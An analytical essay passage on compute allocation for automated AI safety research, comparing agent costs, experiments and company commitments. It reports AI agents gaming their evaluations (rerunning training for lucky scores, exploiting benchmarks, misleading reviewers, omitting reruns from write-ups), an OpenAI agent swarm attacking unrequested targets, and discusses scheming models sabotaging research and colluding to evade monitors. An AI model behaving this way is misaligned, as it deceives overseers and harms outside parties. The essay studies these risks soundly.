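Two experiments at Anthropic give other values. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Computing and model use together cost about $22 per agent-hour. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents train faults such as deception and flattery out of small models. Each agent cost about $4 per hour to run, and each method it tried was allotted one Nvidia H200 for about half an hour.

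The next table converts these costs into chips at $3.49 per GPU-hour, the rental price Zhou and colleagues use. It divides the illustration's 170,000 H100e among the agents and assumes that each of Chen and colleagues' agents keeps one H200 busy all the time. The last column again treats an agent's hour as equal to a person's.

| Type of research | Cost per agent-hour | Chips per agent | Agents | Full-time human researchers |
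|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a small model's general ability | $28.50 | 8.2 | 21,000 | 62,000 |
| Supervising a strong model with a weak one | $22 | 6.3 | 27,000 | 81,000 |
| Correcting a known fault | $7.50 | 2.1 | 79,000 | 240,000 |

Experiments thus reduce the estimate from between 410,000 and 3.2 million agents to between 62,000 and 240,000. The true number might be a little higher, because developers charge more for their models than the chips cost to run.

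But all three experiments mainly used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and a leader would also want to test safety methods on its largest ones. Chen and colleagues warn that harder faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and that researchers might need many long runs to observe them reliably. If each agent needed 100 chips for experiments, the 170,000 chips would support at most 1,700 agents, equivalent to about 5,100 people.

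The split between thinking and experiments also depends on which model does the research. Across 396 runs in *RECLAIM*, tokens cost $1,059 and GPU time cost $3,776. Tokens made up 1% of the cost with the cheapest model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, but 39% with the most expensive, Muse Spark 1.2.

Some research needs very little compute for experiments. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), an agent improved software that writes strategies for simulated games of cooperation. Each set of simulations took seconds, and the agent was the largest expense. A leader could probably run far more agents on work like this, such as theory, checking code or reading records of what other models have done.

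### More researchers or faster ones

Finnveden's 600,000 months of research could come from a few very fast researchers or many slow ones. It depends on how the work divides among parallel streams. With 20 million tokens per second, 50 tokens per second in each stream and 100 tokens for each second of research, the possibilities include:

| How the 100 tokens divide | Researchers | Months of work each does in a month |
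|---|---|---|
| 1 stream of 100 | 400,000 | 1.5 |
| 10 streams of 10 | 40,000 | 15 |
| 100 streams of 1 | 4,000 | 150 |

A leader with only a few months would prefer the fast researchers, because some discoveries have to come before others. *Before smart AI there will be many mediocre or specialized* suggests that an AI could split into 10 copies, follow 10 lines of thought, and then have every copy read all the results, because models read much faster than they write. Splitting works only for problems that divide well, because step-by-step reasoning can go no faster than one copy can write.

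Adding more chips of the same kind mostly increases the number of streams, but making each stream faster requires different hardware or software. In *LLMs can be faster*, the writer Gwern follows specialized chips from companies such as Groq and Cerebras for this reason, and argues that AI systems could become much faster than people even if they never become much more intelligent.

However, faster thinking hardly helps when experiments take most of the time. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the median agent turn took four seconds, a full evaluation took 26 minutes and a typical job of trial-and-error training took 1.6 hours. If the agents had worked instantly but run the same experiments, they would have finished in about 95 hours instead of 104. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a similar case, in which about 90% of a ten-week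 project was spent training or waiting for chips.

The simulated games are again the exception. The agent's work took 41% of the total time, and most of the rest was spent waiting for a second language model to write strategies. If both models had been 10 times as fast, the project would have gone about six to nine times as fast.

Wen and colleagues write that thousands of automated researchers could in principle compress months of human research into hours. That could be true if most of the experiments are independent. In their own setup, a training run took up to two hours, so 10 experiments that each depended on the one before could take up to 20 hours, no matter how many researchers were available. A developer with more chips may be able to shorten a large run by spreading it over more of them, but it would still have to run dependent experiments one at a time.

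### More copies or a better model

A rival with a better model could make up for some of a leader's fivefold advantage in chips. In research that is nearly all thinking, the rival would match the leader if its model needed a fifth as many tokens for the same work.

In research that depends on experiments, saving tokens matters much less. With the costs in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, an agent that used a fifth as many tokens would need 7.6 chips instead of 8.2, so the rival could run only about 8% more agents. To gain much more, it would have to choose its experiments well enough to get the same results from about a fifth as many.

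A larger model is attractive to the leader because running the model uses only a small share of each agent's chips. If the larger model takes five times as much computing per token, each agent needs about 11 chips instead of 8.2, and the fleet can run 27% fewer agents. The larger model is worth using if each agent gets at least 36% more done. If the agents used chips only to run the model, each would have to get at least five times as much done.

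A leader can also use its extra chips to train a better model and still run more copies than its rival. Under the 2023 training rule, the best use of five times the compute is to train a model with √5, or about 2.2, times as many parameters. The leader could then run about 2.2 times as many copies as its rival, and each copy would be better.

Below some level of ability, extra copies of a model may be worth nothing. *AlphaLab* (2026) describes a system that plans and runs series of 50 experiments for $150 to $200 per series. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both found ways to improve the training of language models, but GPT-5.1-mini produced no trustworthy results on that task because it could not measure its results correctly or fix bugs in its software. A thousand copies would have produced many more results, and someone would have had to check which, if any, were right.

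Weaker models do have one advantage for safety work. *Before smart AI there will be many mediocre or specialized* argues that if a group of AI systems reaches its conclusions through many small steps, people can follow and check most of those steps, whereas a much more capable model might make leaps that nobody can follow. Finnveden has since conceded that newer reasoning models weaken part of this argument, because developers seem to train them on the final result of a long chain of thought. That training does less to keep the intermediate steps understandable.

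## Whether more copies produce more safety research

A large fleet of chips could run tens of thousands of automated researchers, but this helps only if they do good work and someone can recognize it. Anthropic has tried automated researchers on two kinds of safety problem, with impressive results. Other groups gave agents less convenient problems in 2026, and the agents mostly failed.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

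People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen and colleagues imitated this situation with two small open-weight models. A weak "teacher" labels training examples, often wrongly, and a stronger "student" learns from the labels. In the main task, each label marks one of two chatbot answers as better. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for training methods that would let the student outperform its teacher.

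The score for each method was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the answers right, and the student would get 80% if it learned from correct labels. A method that brings the student to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Each copy worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and sent its answers to a separate server that returned the score. The copies shared their findings on a forum and could use each other's code. Each began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as trying interpretability tools, which researchers use to examine what happens inside a model.

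Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The nine copies reached 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary of the experiment, reports that copies without separate suggestions soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. They still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers.

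This comparison favors the agents. At eight hours a day, the two people would have worked about 112 hours in a week, a seventh of the agents' total, and they only tuned methods that others had invented. The agents could also submit unlimited answers, and their scores seem to have come from the same test as the final result, so they could fit their methods to that test.

Results on new tasks are a better measure of the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that train Anthropic's products. The method raised the score by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect that their own set-up caused this result, and they tried only one method. But they found that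 the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents had worked with.

Some agents bypassed the problem. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right, so it had the student choose that answer and ignore the teacher. Another found that it could run the code it was supposed to judge. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

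### Ten known faults

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported on more familiar faults. They chose ten, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train it out of an open-weight model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each copy proposed a method, trained the model, got a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

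Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. The score on each was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 60% to 70% has closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement.

The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they nearly always helped in longer conversations where another AI tried to provoke the fault. When the agents had only one benchmark to aim at, their methods did not carry over in this way.

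Twenty-eight people who had published on these faults each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. However, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own, which suggests the agents did not lack ideas for problems of this kind.

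The methods also lowered scores for following instructions for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods passed the check on side effects because it could only detect drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. A company would probably want a stricter check before using them in a product.

In the most realistic test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had already received some training in good behavior. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on an audit of its behavior, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This result is more encouraging than the attempt with Sonnet 4. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the model's score on that audit, while Anthropic's full training presumably served many other purposes.

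### Inventing a method and writing a paper

Like both Anthropic experiments, a test by Epoch AI gave agents an automatic score to raise, but it compared their results with a much stronger human result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. That paper, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), introduced SDPO, which lets a model learn from written feedback, such as error messages, as well as from whether an attempt succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access.

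GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, or 15% after an adjustment for its slower training, and it seems to have copied older methods to do so. Fable 5 achieved no gain, perhaps partly because Anthropic deliberately limits its abilities in advanced AI research.

Two newer models had probably learned about SDPO in training, so Epoch AI could see whether knowing the answer was enough for them to succeed. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, and Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several bad results. Neither fully matched the original, so the agents had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

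Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used expert review instead of an automatic score. They gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results as they would for a leading conference. One question came from researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute and concerned the "personas" that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables is given data unlike its training data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and separate credits for GPUs.

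The reviewers gave one paper two points out of six and the other one point, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help, including repairing faulty GPU servers and running hundreds of experiments. In an earlier survey, nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this had expected the agents to hit errors they could not resolve. But the agents showed poor judgment about what to investigate. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, based mostly on small artificial tests, and wrote a paper arguing that no such method would work. The paper's reviewer called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

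Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues think more reasoning at each step might improve the results, but more time or money probably wouldn't. They reran the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent its $3,000 in just over two days and failed in similar ways.

Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders acknowledge that they had publicly doubted that AI would soon improve itself rapidly.

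Stronger models have come out since these tests, but they still fall short on everyday research work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these newer models did not meet the standard for employees either.

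Epoch AI's task also had an automatic score, so that can't be the only reason the agents did so much better in Anthropic's experiments. The human standard was also lower in Anthropic's experiments, where the agents had to beat retuned old methods or untested proposals, while in Epoch AI's test they had to equal a finished piece of research. Each attempt in Anthropic's experiments also took only half an hour to two hours of training, so the agents could fail many times. Extra copies probably help most under those conditions.

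### What extra copies do not supply

A developer that runs more copies gets more results, and it needs better tests to tell which ones are real. The benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' study had about 200 questions each, so the score of a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If 150 methods have no effect and their errors are independent, the highest-scoring one will still seem to raise the score by about nine points. With 150,000 such methods, the highest-scoring one will seem to raise it by about 16.

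A benchmark that the agents never see will expose most of these flukes, but people have to find or build one for each fault. Chen and colleagues read roughly 25 questions and 25 answers before accepting each benchmark. New or rare faults may have no benchmark.

People also have to review the work. Each agent in that study tested about 30 methods in two days. At that rate, 10,000 agents would test 150,000 methods a day. Spending an hour reviewing each of the best 1% would take 1,500 hours a day, or nearly 190 full-time reviewers.

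AI can do part of the reviewing. Chen and colleagues required each agent to describe its method in a short paper before it saw any results, and other copies of Opus 4.8 checked the code against the description. They still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent trained the same model again, hoping to get a better score by chance. Ten thousand agents would cheat about 3,600 times a day at the same rate.

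Owen and Bye had a worse experience. Both their agents also reran nearly identical training to get better scores. GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention the reruns in its write-up, and both agents described at length new mechanisms that had very little effect. The researchers concluded that a person would have to check all the agents' work carefully. If people have to do a tenth of a project at their own speed, no number of copies can make the whole project more than ten times as fast.

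Some steps also have to happen in order. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, gives two examples in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*. A model that recognizes a test may behave well only during the test, so researchers need ways to detect this before they can rely on such tests. They also need evidence that two models won't collude before they use one to watch the other. Hobbhahn adds that physical security and a company's habits may take months or years to change, no matter how much AI labor is available.

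Developers may also lack data for training good automated researchers. Carlsmith, in an essay on automating alignment research, points out that the field is young, with few examples of excellent work and few experts who can give feedback. Extra copies can write more papers, but these add few good examples until someone has judged them. Experiments also limit how much extra copies can do, because agents in several studies needed more chips to run experiments than to do their own thinking.

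### Which safety research needs the most chips

Some kinds of safety research need far more computing power than others. Those that need little include theory, writing tests of a model's behavior, and searching for prompts that make it misbehave. Hobbhahn imagines a colony of agents that constantly improves a million complex test scenarios.

Safety research on the largest models can take an enormous amount of computing power. Anthropic's interpretability researchers once wrote that finding all the "features" (patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts) in Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more computing power than training the model had. Carlsmith suggests that if ordinary pre-training turned out to produce models that secretly seek power, researchers might have to compare many ways of pre-training, and the computing power needed would rise quickly.

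| Research | Chips for experiments | How people can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, threat models and overall plans | Almost none | Mainly by argument |
| Finding prompts that cause misbehavior | Few | See whether the model misbehaves |
| Training known faults out of small models | About two per agent | Benchmarks, including unseen ones |
| Finding every feature in a large model | More than for training it | Check predictions about the model's behavior |
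| Comparing ways to pre-train large models | Enough for many large training runs | Test the finished models, which might hide faults |

A leader could run the most copies on theory, but people would have the most trouble judging the results. Experimental work would be easier to judge but would need far more chips per agent. Searching for harmful prompts takes little compute and the results are easy to check, so it seems a good use of many copies.

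Hobbhahn also asks which safety method could turn $1 billion of computing power into a predictable improvement. His best candidate is training a monitor, a model that watches another for bad behavior, against an opponent that keeps learning to evade it. He thinks a developer could spend more than $1 million on this and still see steady gains, but $1 million is only a thousandth of the amount he asks about.

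### Why copies share mistakes

All copies of a model have the same weights, so they have the same knowledge, habits and blind spots. Their answers differ because a model usually chooses its words partly at random, and because each copy may have different notes and instructions. Averaging many answers removes the random errors but leaves the shared ones. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, averaging the estimates of n copies is as accurate as averaging

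n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates.

| Correlation between copies | 10 copies are worth | 1,000 copies are worth | Unlimited copies are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The correlation surely depends on the task and is hard to guess, but copies tend to have the same ideas. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic approach, which came from a well-known paper. That approach may well be right, but if it isn't, adding a thousand copies might not lead to any others being tried.

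Different models can share faults too. Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all reran training to try to get a better score by luck. GPT-5.6 Sol also repeated nearly all of Opus 4.8's failures on the question about tables.

A second copy can still catch some of the first one's errors. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents access to a reviewer that saw only the finished paper. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts and never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. But it was too lenient, usually rating the papers as weak rejections, and it mixed the serious objections with many minor ones. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats. In Chen and colleagues' study, Opus 4.8 also checked other copies of Opus 4.8 for cheating, so the 2.4% figure would leave out any cheating that the model doesn't recognize.

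Developers can reduce the overlap by giving agents different starting suggestions, which helped Wen and colleagues' agents a good deal. A leader could also have models from several companies review each other's work. Human researchers share mistakes too, since they read the same papers and attend the same universities, but their brains differ more than copies of one model do.

### How automation could fail

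Carlsmith's goal for automation is an AI system that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. A developer that built one might still lack the time, chips, money or staff to do enough research with it. Research at that level might also not be enough, no matter how much the developer did.

Or the developer might never get such a system, even if its models are clever enough, for several reasons:

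- The model cheats on whatever test the developer uses to judge its work.
- It tells researchers what they want to hear.
- It produces work that nobody knows how to judge.
- The developer has too little data to train it well, or puts too little effort into adapting it to the work.
- The model is scheming, which means that it secretly pursues power and deliberately does bad research or holds back its best work.

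How likely these failures are depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith is most optimistic when success can be measured with a number, as in both Anthropic experiments. He is also fairly optimistic about ordinary experimental science, because scientists have a good record of judging each other's work. Kirgis and colleagues' study supports this. Both reviewers were confident that the papers were bad, so the problem was the agents' ability rather than the difficulty of judging their work.

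Carlsmith worries more about conceptual research, such as deciding which threats matter or whether an overall plan for safety makes sense. People can judge it only by thinking and arguing, and experts disagree even about the work humans have already done. A thousand copies could produce many plausible plans without making it easier to choose one.

Scheming would be worse than any honest mistake, because the model would design its errors to escape notice. Extra copies would increase the danger, because if a model schemes, all of its copies may do so, whereas a saboteur on a human research team usually has honest colleagues who might notice. The copies could approve each other's work and leave hidden flaws in the methods the developer uses to make its next model safe.

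The cheating in Chen and colleagues' study was much milder. In eight of the 39 cases, an agent tried to mislead its reviewer about a forbidden plan, but apparently only to get a higher score. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents did not try hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more determined to get a high score might tamper with the scoring.

Carlsmith gave several replies to these worries in 2025. He thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be scheming, and that the first good automated researchers might not scheme either if developers built them in much the same way. Many research tasks are also short and limited, so a model may not need long-term goals to do them. Researchers might learn to detect or prevent scheming, with AI doing much of the work.

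As a last resort, a developer could use models that might be scheming, but only for research that people can check very thoroughly, and only until it can build a model it trusts. Carlsmith considers this very dangerous and would first look for another plan, such as slowing down AI development.

He also thinks that progress in experimental research could make conceptual research easier to judge. Automated researchers could run many experiments on methods of judging difficult work, such as splitting it into small parts or having AI systems debate it. They could also improve the tools for looking inside models, which would help people judge which ones to trust. Anthropic has a similar hope for its experiment with weak teachers. If a method worked in general, developers could use it to train automated researchers on problems that have no clear score. The failure to improve Sonnet 4 suggests this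 is still some way off.

Commercial pressure may also help. Companies that want AI to do their other research lose money when it cheats or flatters them, so they have good reason to fix these faults. Carlsmith doubts that this will be enough, because other fields may depend less on conceptual work than safety research does, and the fixes may come too late.

### The case for automating some of it now

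Hobbhahn thinks developers should already be automating what they can. He distinguishes carrying out a procedure that people have designed from doing the research itself, which includes choosing what to try. Writing before either of Anthropic's experiments, he thought AI could already take over many safety procedures but probably not the research.

He suggests, for example, that a developer prepare checks before each new model is ready. Once training ends, the developer would test whether the model hides its abilities, would collude with other models, or shows signs of serious misalignment. If the model passed, the developer could immediately use it to monitor other models, search for their weaknesses and write new tests. Each model would then help make the next one safer from its first day.

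Hobbhahn expects better models to soon make almost all of this preparation obsolete, but he thinks a head start of a few months or years is worth the effort because a short period may decide how well the arrival of advanced AI goes. He considers it a bad plan to wait for a very capable system and tell it to solve alignment, because the developer would not know whether to trust the system, what exactly to ask for, or how to recognize a good answer.

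The later evidence mostly supports his view. Anthropic's agents did somewhat more than he expected, inventing their own methods once people had chosen the problem and built the tests. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer, and they did this badly.

Hobbhahn recommends that safety researchers prepare by developing many measures of progress that are hard to cheat on, and by describing projects in enough detail to give to an agent. He thinks this works best for projects that many agents can pursue at once. If he is right, a leader with spare chips may soon run short of good problems and trustworthy tests, so it would need people working on both well before it had those chips.

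## Whether a leader would spend its chips on safety

Leading developers have no idle chips for safety research, so they must take chips away from serving customers, who pay for them, or from capability research, which keeps their models ahead.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies publish how they divide their computing power and let auditors check it. In their made-up example, capability research takes 64%, serving customers takes 19%, and serving customers whose conversations go back into training takes another 2%. Misuse filters and research that does not improve capabilities take 4% each, and 7% sits idle. In a second example, where the company deliberately slows down, capability research falls to 20% and customers get 51%, so most of the freed chips go to customers rather than to safety.

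Anthropic reported that about 6% of its R&D compute went to safety research in one week of July 2026, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Research took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, so safety research probably gets 3% to 4% of its total compute. Anthropic calls the 6% conservative because it leaves out safety filters and any work that improves both safety and capabilities. It adds that safety research often needs fewer chips than training a leading model, so the share of compute understates the effort.

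### What moving 10% or 30% would cost

Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $45 billion a year by May 2026, and that the company was expected to spend about $6 billion on compute in the second quarter, or $24 billion at an annual rate. For a rough estimate, suppose that 40% of Anthropic's chips still served customers, as in 2025, and that revenue is proportional to the number of chips serving them. Moving 10% of all its chips from customers to safety work would then cut revenue by a quarter, because it would take a quarter of the chips that serve customers. Moving 30% would cut revenue by three quarters.

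For research, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress ∝ labor^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Moving 10% of the fleet to safety would take a sixth of the research chips and slow progress to (5/6)^0.45, or 92%, of its former speed. Moving 30% would take half of the research chips.

| | 10% of the fleet | 30% of the fleet |
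|---|---|---|
| Rent for those chips | $2.4 billion a year | $7.2 billion a year |
| Revenue lost if they come from customers | $11 billion a year | $34 billion a year |
| Slowdown if they come from capability research | 8% | 27% |
| Time until a rival erases a six-month lead | Over 6 years | Just under 2 years |

The last row assumes that the chips come from research and that the rival keeps going at the leader's old speed.

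The estimates of lost revenue are probably too high, because a company short of chips would first turn away the customers who pay least. But the chips clearly earn several times their rent. The company could rent more chips for safety research instead, but while customers are waiting, it would give up nearly as much income by not using the new chips to serve them. Compute has also become a larger expense since May. At the third-quarter rate Josh You estimates, renting a tenth of the fleet would cost almost $4 billion a year.

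A leader seems to lose less by taking chips from research. The estimate is optimistic, though, because the formula holds labor constant, and much of a laboratory's labor now runs on the same chips. If all of that labor came from AI and shrank along with the experiments, the slowdowns would be 17% and 50%, and the six-month lead would last three years or one year, respectively. Even then, a leader could apparently move a tenth of its chips to safety, nearly three times the share Anthropic seems to use for it now, without much danger of losing its lead soon.

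*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model, in which a regulator tries to minimize the chance of a catastrophe, to compare taking chips from customers with taking them from capability research. Taking chips from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. Taking them from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but society also spends longer at each level of danger, and customers wait longer for better models. If customers will gain a great deal once the period of rapid progress ends, delay does more harm, and the chips should come from customers. Otherwise, some should come from research too.

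In Gan's main case, moving chips from serving customers to safety research early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger was lower to begin with. Cutting capability research as well improves the result by no more than one percentage point. These numbers depend on Gan's assumption about how well safety research works, which is the least certain part of the question. A company would also count its own lost revenue more heavily than a regulator would, so it would be more reluctant to take chips from customers.

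### Would companies put their AI researchers on safety?

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both plan to have AI systems do much of the research that makes later systems safe. Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, doubts that companies will use their AI systems this way, even if the systems can do the work. The companies already employ many human researchers and assign most of them to capabilities. Dickens argues that if it made sense to have most automated researchers work on safety, it would make sense to have most human researchers do so now.

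The companies' usual reason is that they must keep up with competitors. Dickens expects this reason to be just as strong when the first company builds AI researchers as good as people, because the second company will probably be a few months behind at most. The leader will again say that it can't spare its researchers, and may keep saying so until its models are dangerous.

A company could answer that today's models are not dangerous enough to justify the switch, and that later ones will be. Dickens accepts that a perfectly altruistic company might prioritize capabilities now and switch to safety at the critical moment. But he sees little reason to expect this from actual companies, and would find a promise to switch later easier to believe if they already prioritized safety over capabilities.

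Others reply that a company may not need to change the share of its resources it spends on safety. If that share stays at 5% and AI makes all the company's researchers far more productive, safety research speeds up along with everything else. Dickens agrees that 5% might be enough but thinks it probably won't be.

Extra labor might speed up safety research more than capability research if capability research is short of chips for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, a hundredfold increase in labor makes capability research about 13 times as fast (100^0.55). If safety research depends less on chips, with exponents of, say, 0.9 for labor and 0.1 for compute, the same increase would make it about 63 times as fast (100^0.9), with no change in how the company divides its chips.

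The figure of 0.1 is only an illustration, and it is probably too low for much of the field, since agents' experiments often take more chips than their thinking does. Dickens also points out that Anthropic has justified building leading models partly by saying that safety researchers need them for experiments. If they do, safety research may run short of chips too.

Companies also have commercial reasons to fund some safety work, since customers won't trust an agent that strangers can trick with hidden instructions. Those reasons are probably enough to make a company fix faults that customers notice, but they give it much less reason to study a danger that hasn't yet hurt sales, such as a model that behaves well only while someone is watching.

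Anthropic's figures offer a first test of Dickens's prediction. Safety received about 12% of the compute used for R&D that AI carried out, twice its share of all R&D compute. Anthropic therefore seems to direct its AI researchers toward safety somewhat more than the rest of its research, but about 88% of their compute still goes to other work. This difference matters more as AI does more of the research, and Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. One week at one company is weak evidence, but so far it mostly supports Dickens's prediction.

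### What companies have promised and done

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to that amount, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and researchers could ask for extra chips in between, but its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

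One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the 20% meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% at first with most of it in the fourth year. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, voted to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and did not return to work after Altman came back. His absence left the team without the one person who had enough influence to argue for its chips. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25. Leike wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute".

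OpenAI later said that it had promised the 20% to AI safety in general, not to this team. Tech Brew, citing the New Yorker, reports that the team got only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

A company might keep such a promise and still end up giving safety a very small share of its chips. OpenAI had about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later. A fifth of the 2023 fleet is 20,000 H100e, or 1.2% of the 2025 fleet. "Secured" may also have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the promise larger. A pledge stays meaningful only if it is a share of the current fleet, with agreed rules for counting it.

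Some later steps were more concrete. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some of its training, for two weeks according to Fortune, and introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing required (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Monitoring protects against the models a company already has, but it uses chips that safety researchers might have wanted.

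Anthropic's position changed during the year. In June it wanted the world to have the option of slowing down so that alignment research could keep up, The Decoder reported. But according to Tom's Hardware, it would pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to coordinate on a slower pace. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work now, before models reach critical abilities, could greatly reduce the risk.

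On November 30, without waiting for its rivals, Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). It also temporarily stopped releasing new advanced models to the general public (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is good evidence that a leading company will accept some delay. But delaying a training run frees chips that the company can give to customers or capability experiments as easily as to safety research.

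Amodei still rejects stopping altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that even its best practices fall far short of what is needed.

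None of these steps commits a company to a minimum share of compute for safety research. ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, proposes a 25% minimum that takes effect at a score of 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-6 Astra scores 169. ptd takes the 25% figure from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of a plant's capital cost. ptd admits that 25% is too little for systems that strong, but thinks companies might agree to it.

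Outsiders could probably check such a commitment. Anthropic argues that computing power is among the most verifiable inputs to AI research, in a passage quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job, report the totals about every two weeks, and describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the companies classify as not improving capabilities. They think strong auditing could get the error down to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. The hardest part is classifying the work, because much research makes models both safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen would count all such research as capability work, which prevents companies from inflating their safety figures but gives them less credit for useful safety research.

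### A leader that stops for six months

Suppose a leader has 5 million H100e and a model six months better than its rival's. The rival has 1 million H100e. Like OpenAI in 2025, the leader uses half of its fleet for customers and half for research. It then stops improving its models for six months, moves 30% of the fleet from capability research to safety, and gives the other 20% to customers. Safety researchers get 1.5 million H100e, more than the rival's entire fleet. The leader can also serve 40% more customers, so its income may rise at first.

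After six months the rival has a model as good as the leader's. But the leader still has five times as many chips (8.7 million H100e to the rival's 1.7 million) if both fleets triple each year and the leader's income has paid for its new ones.

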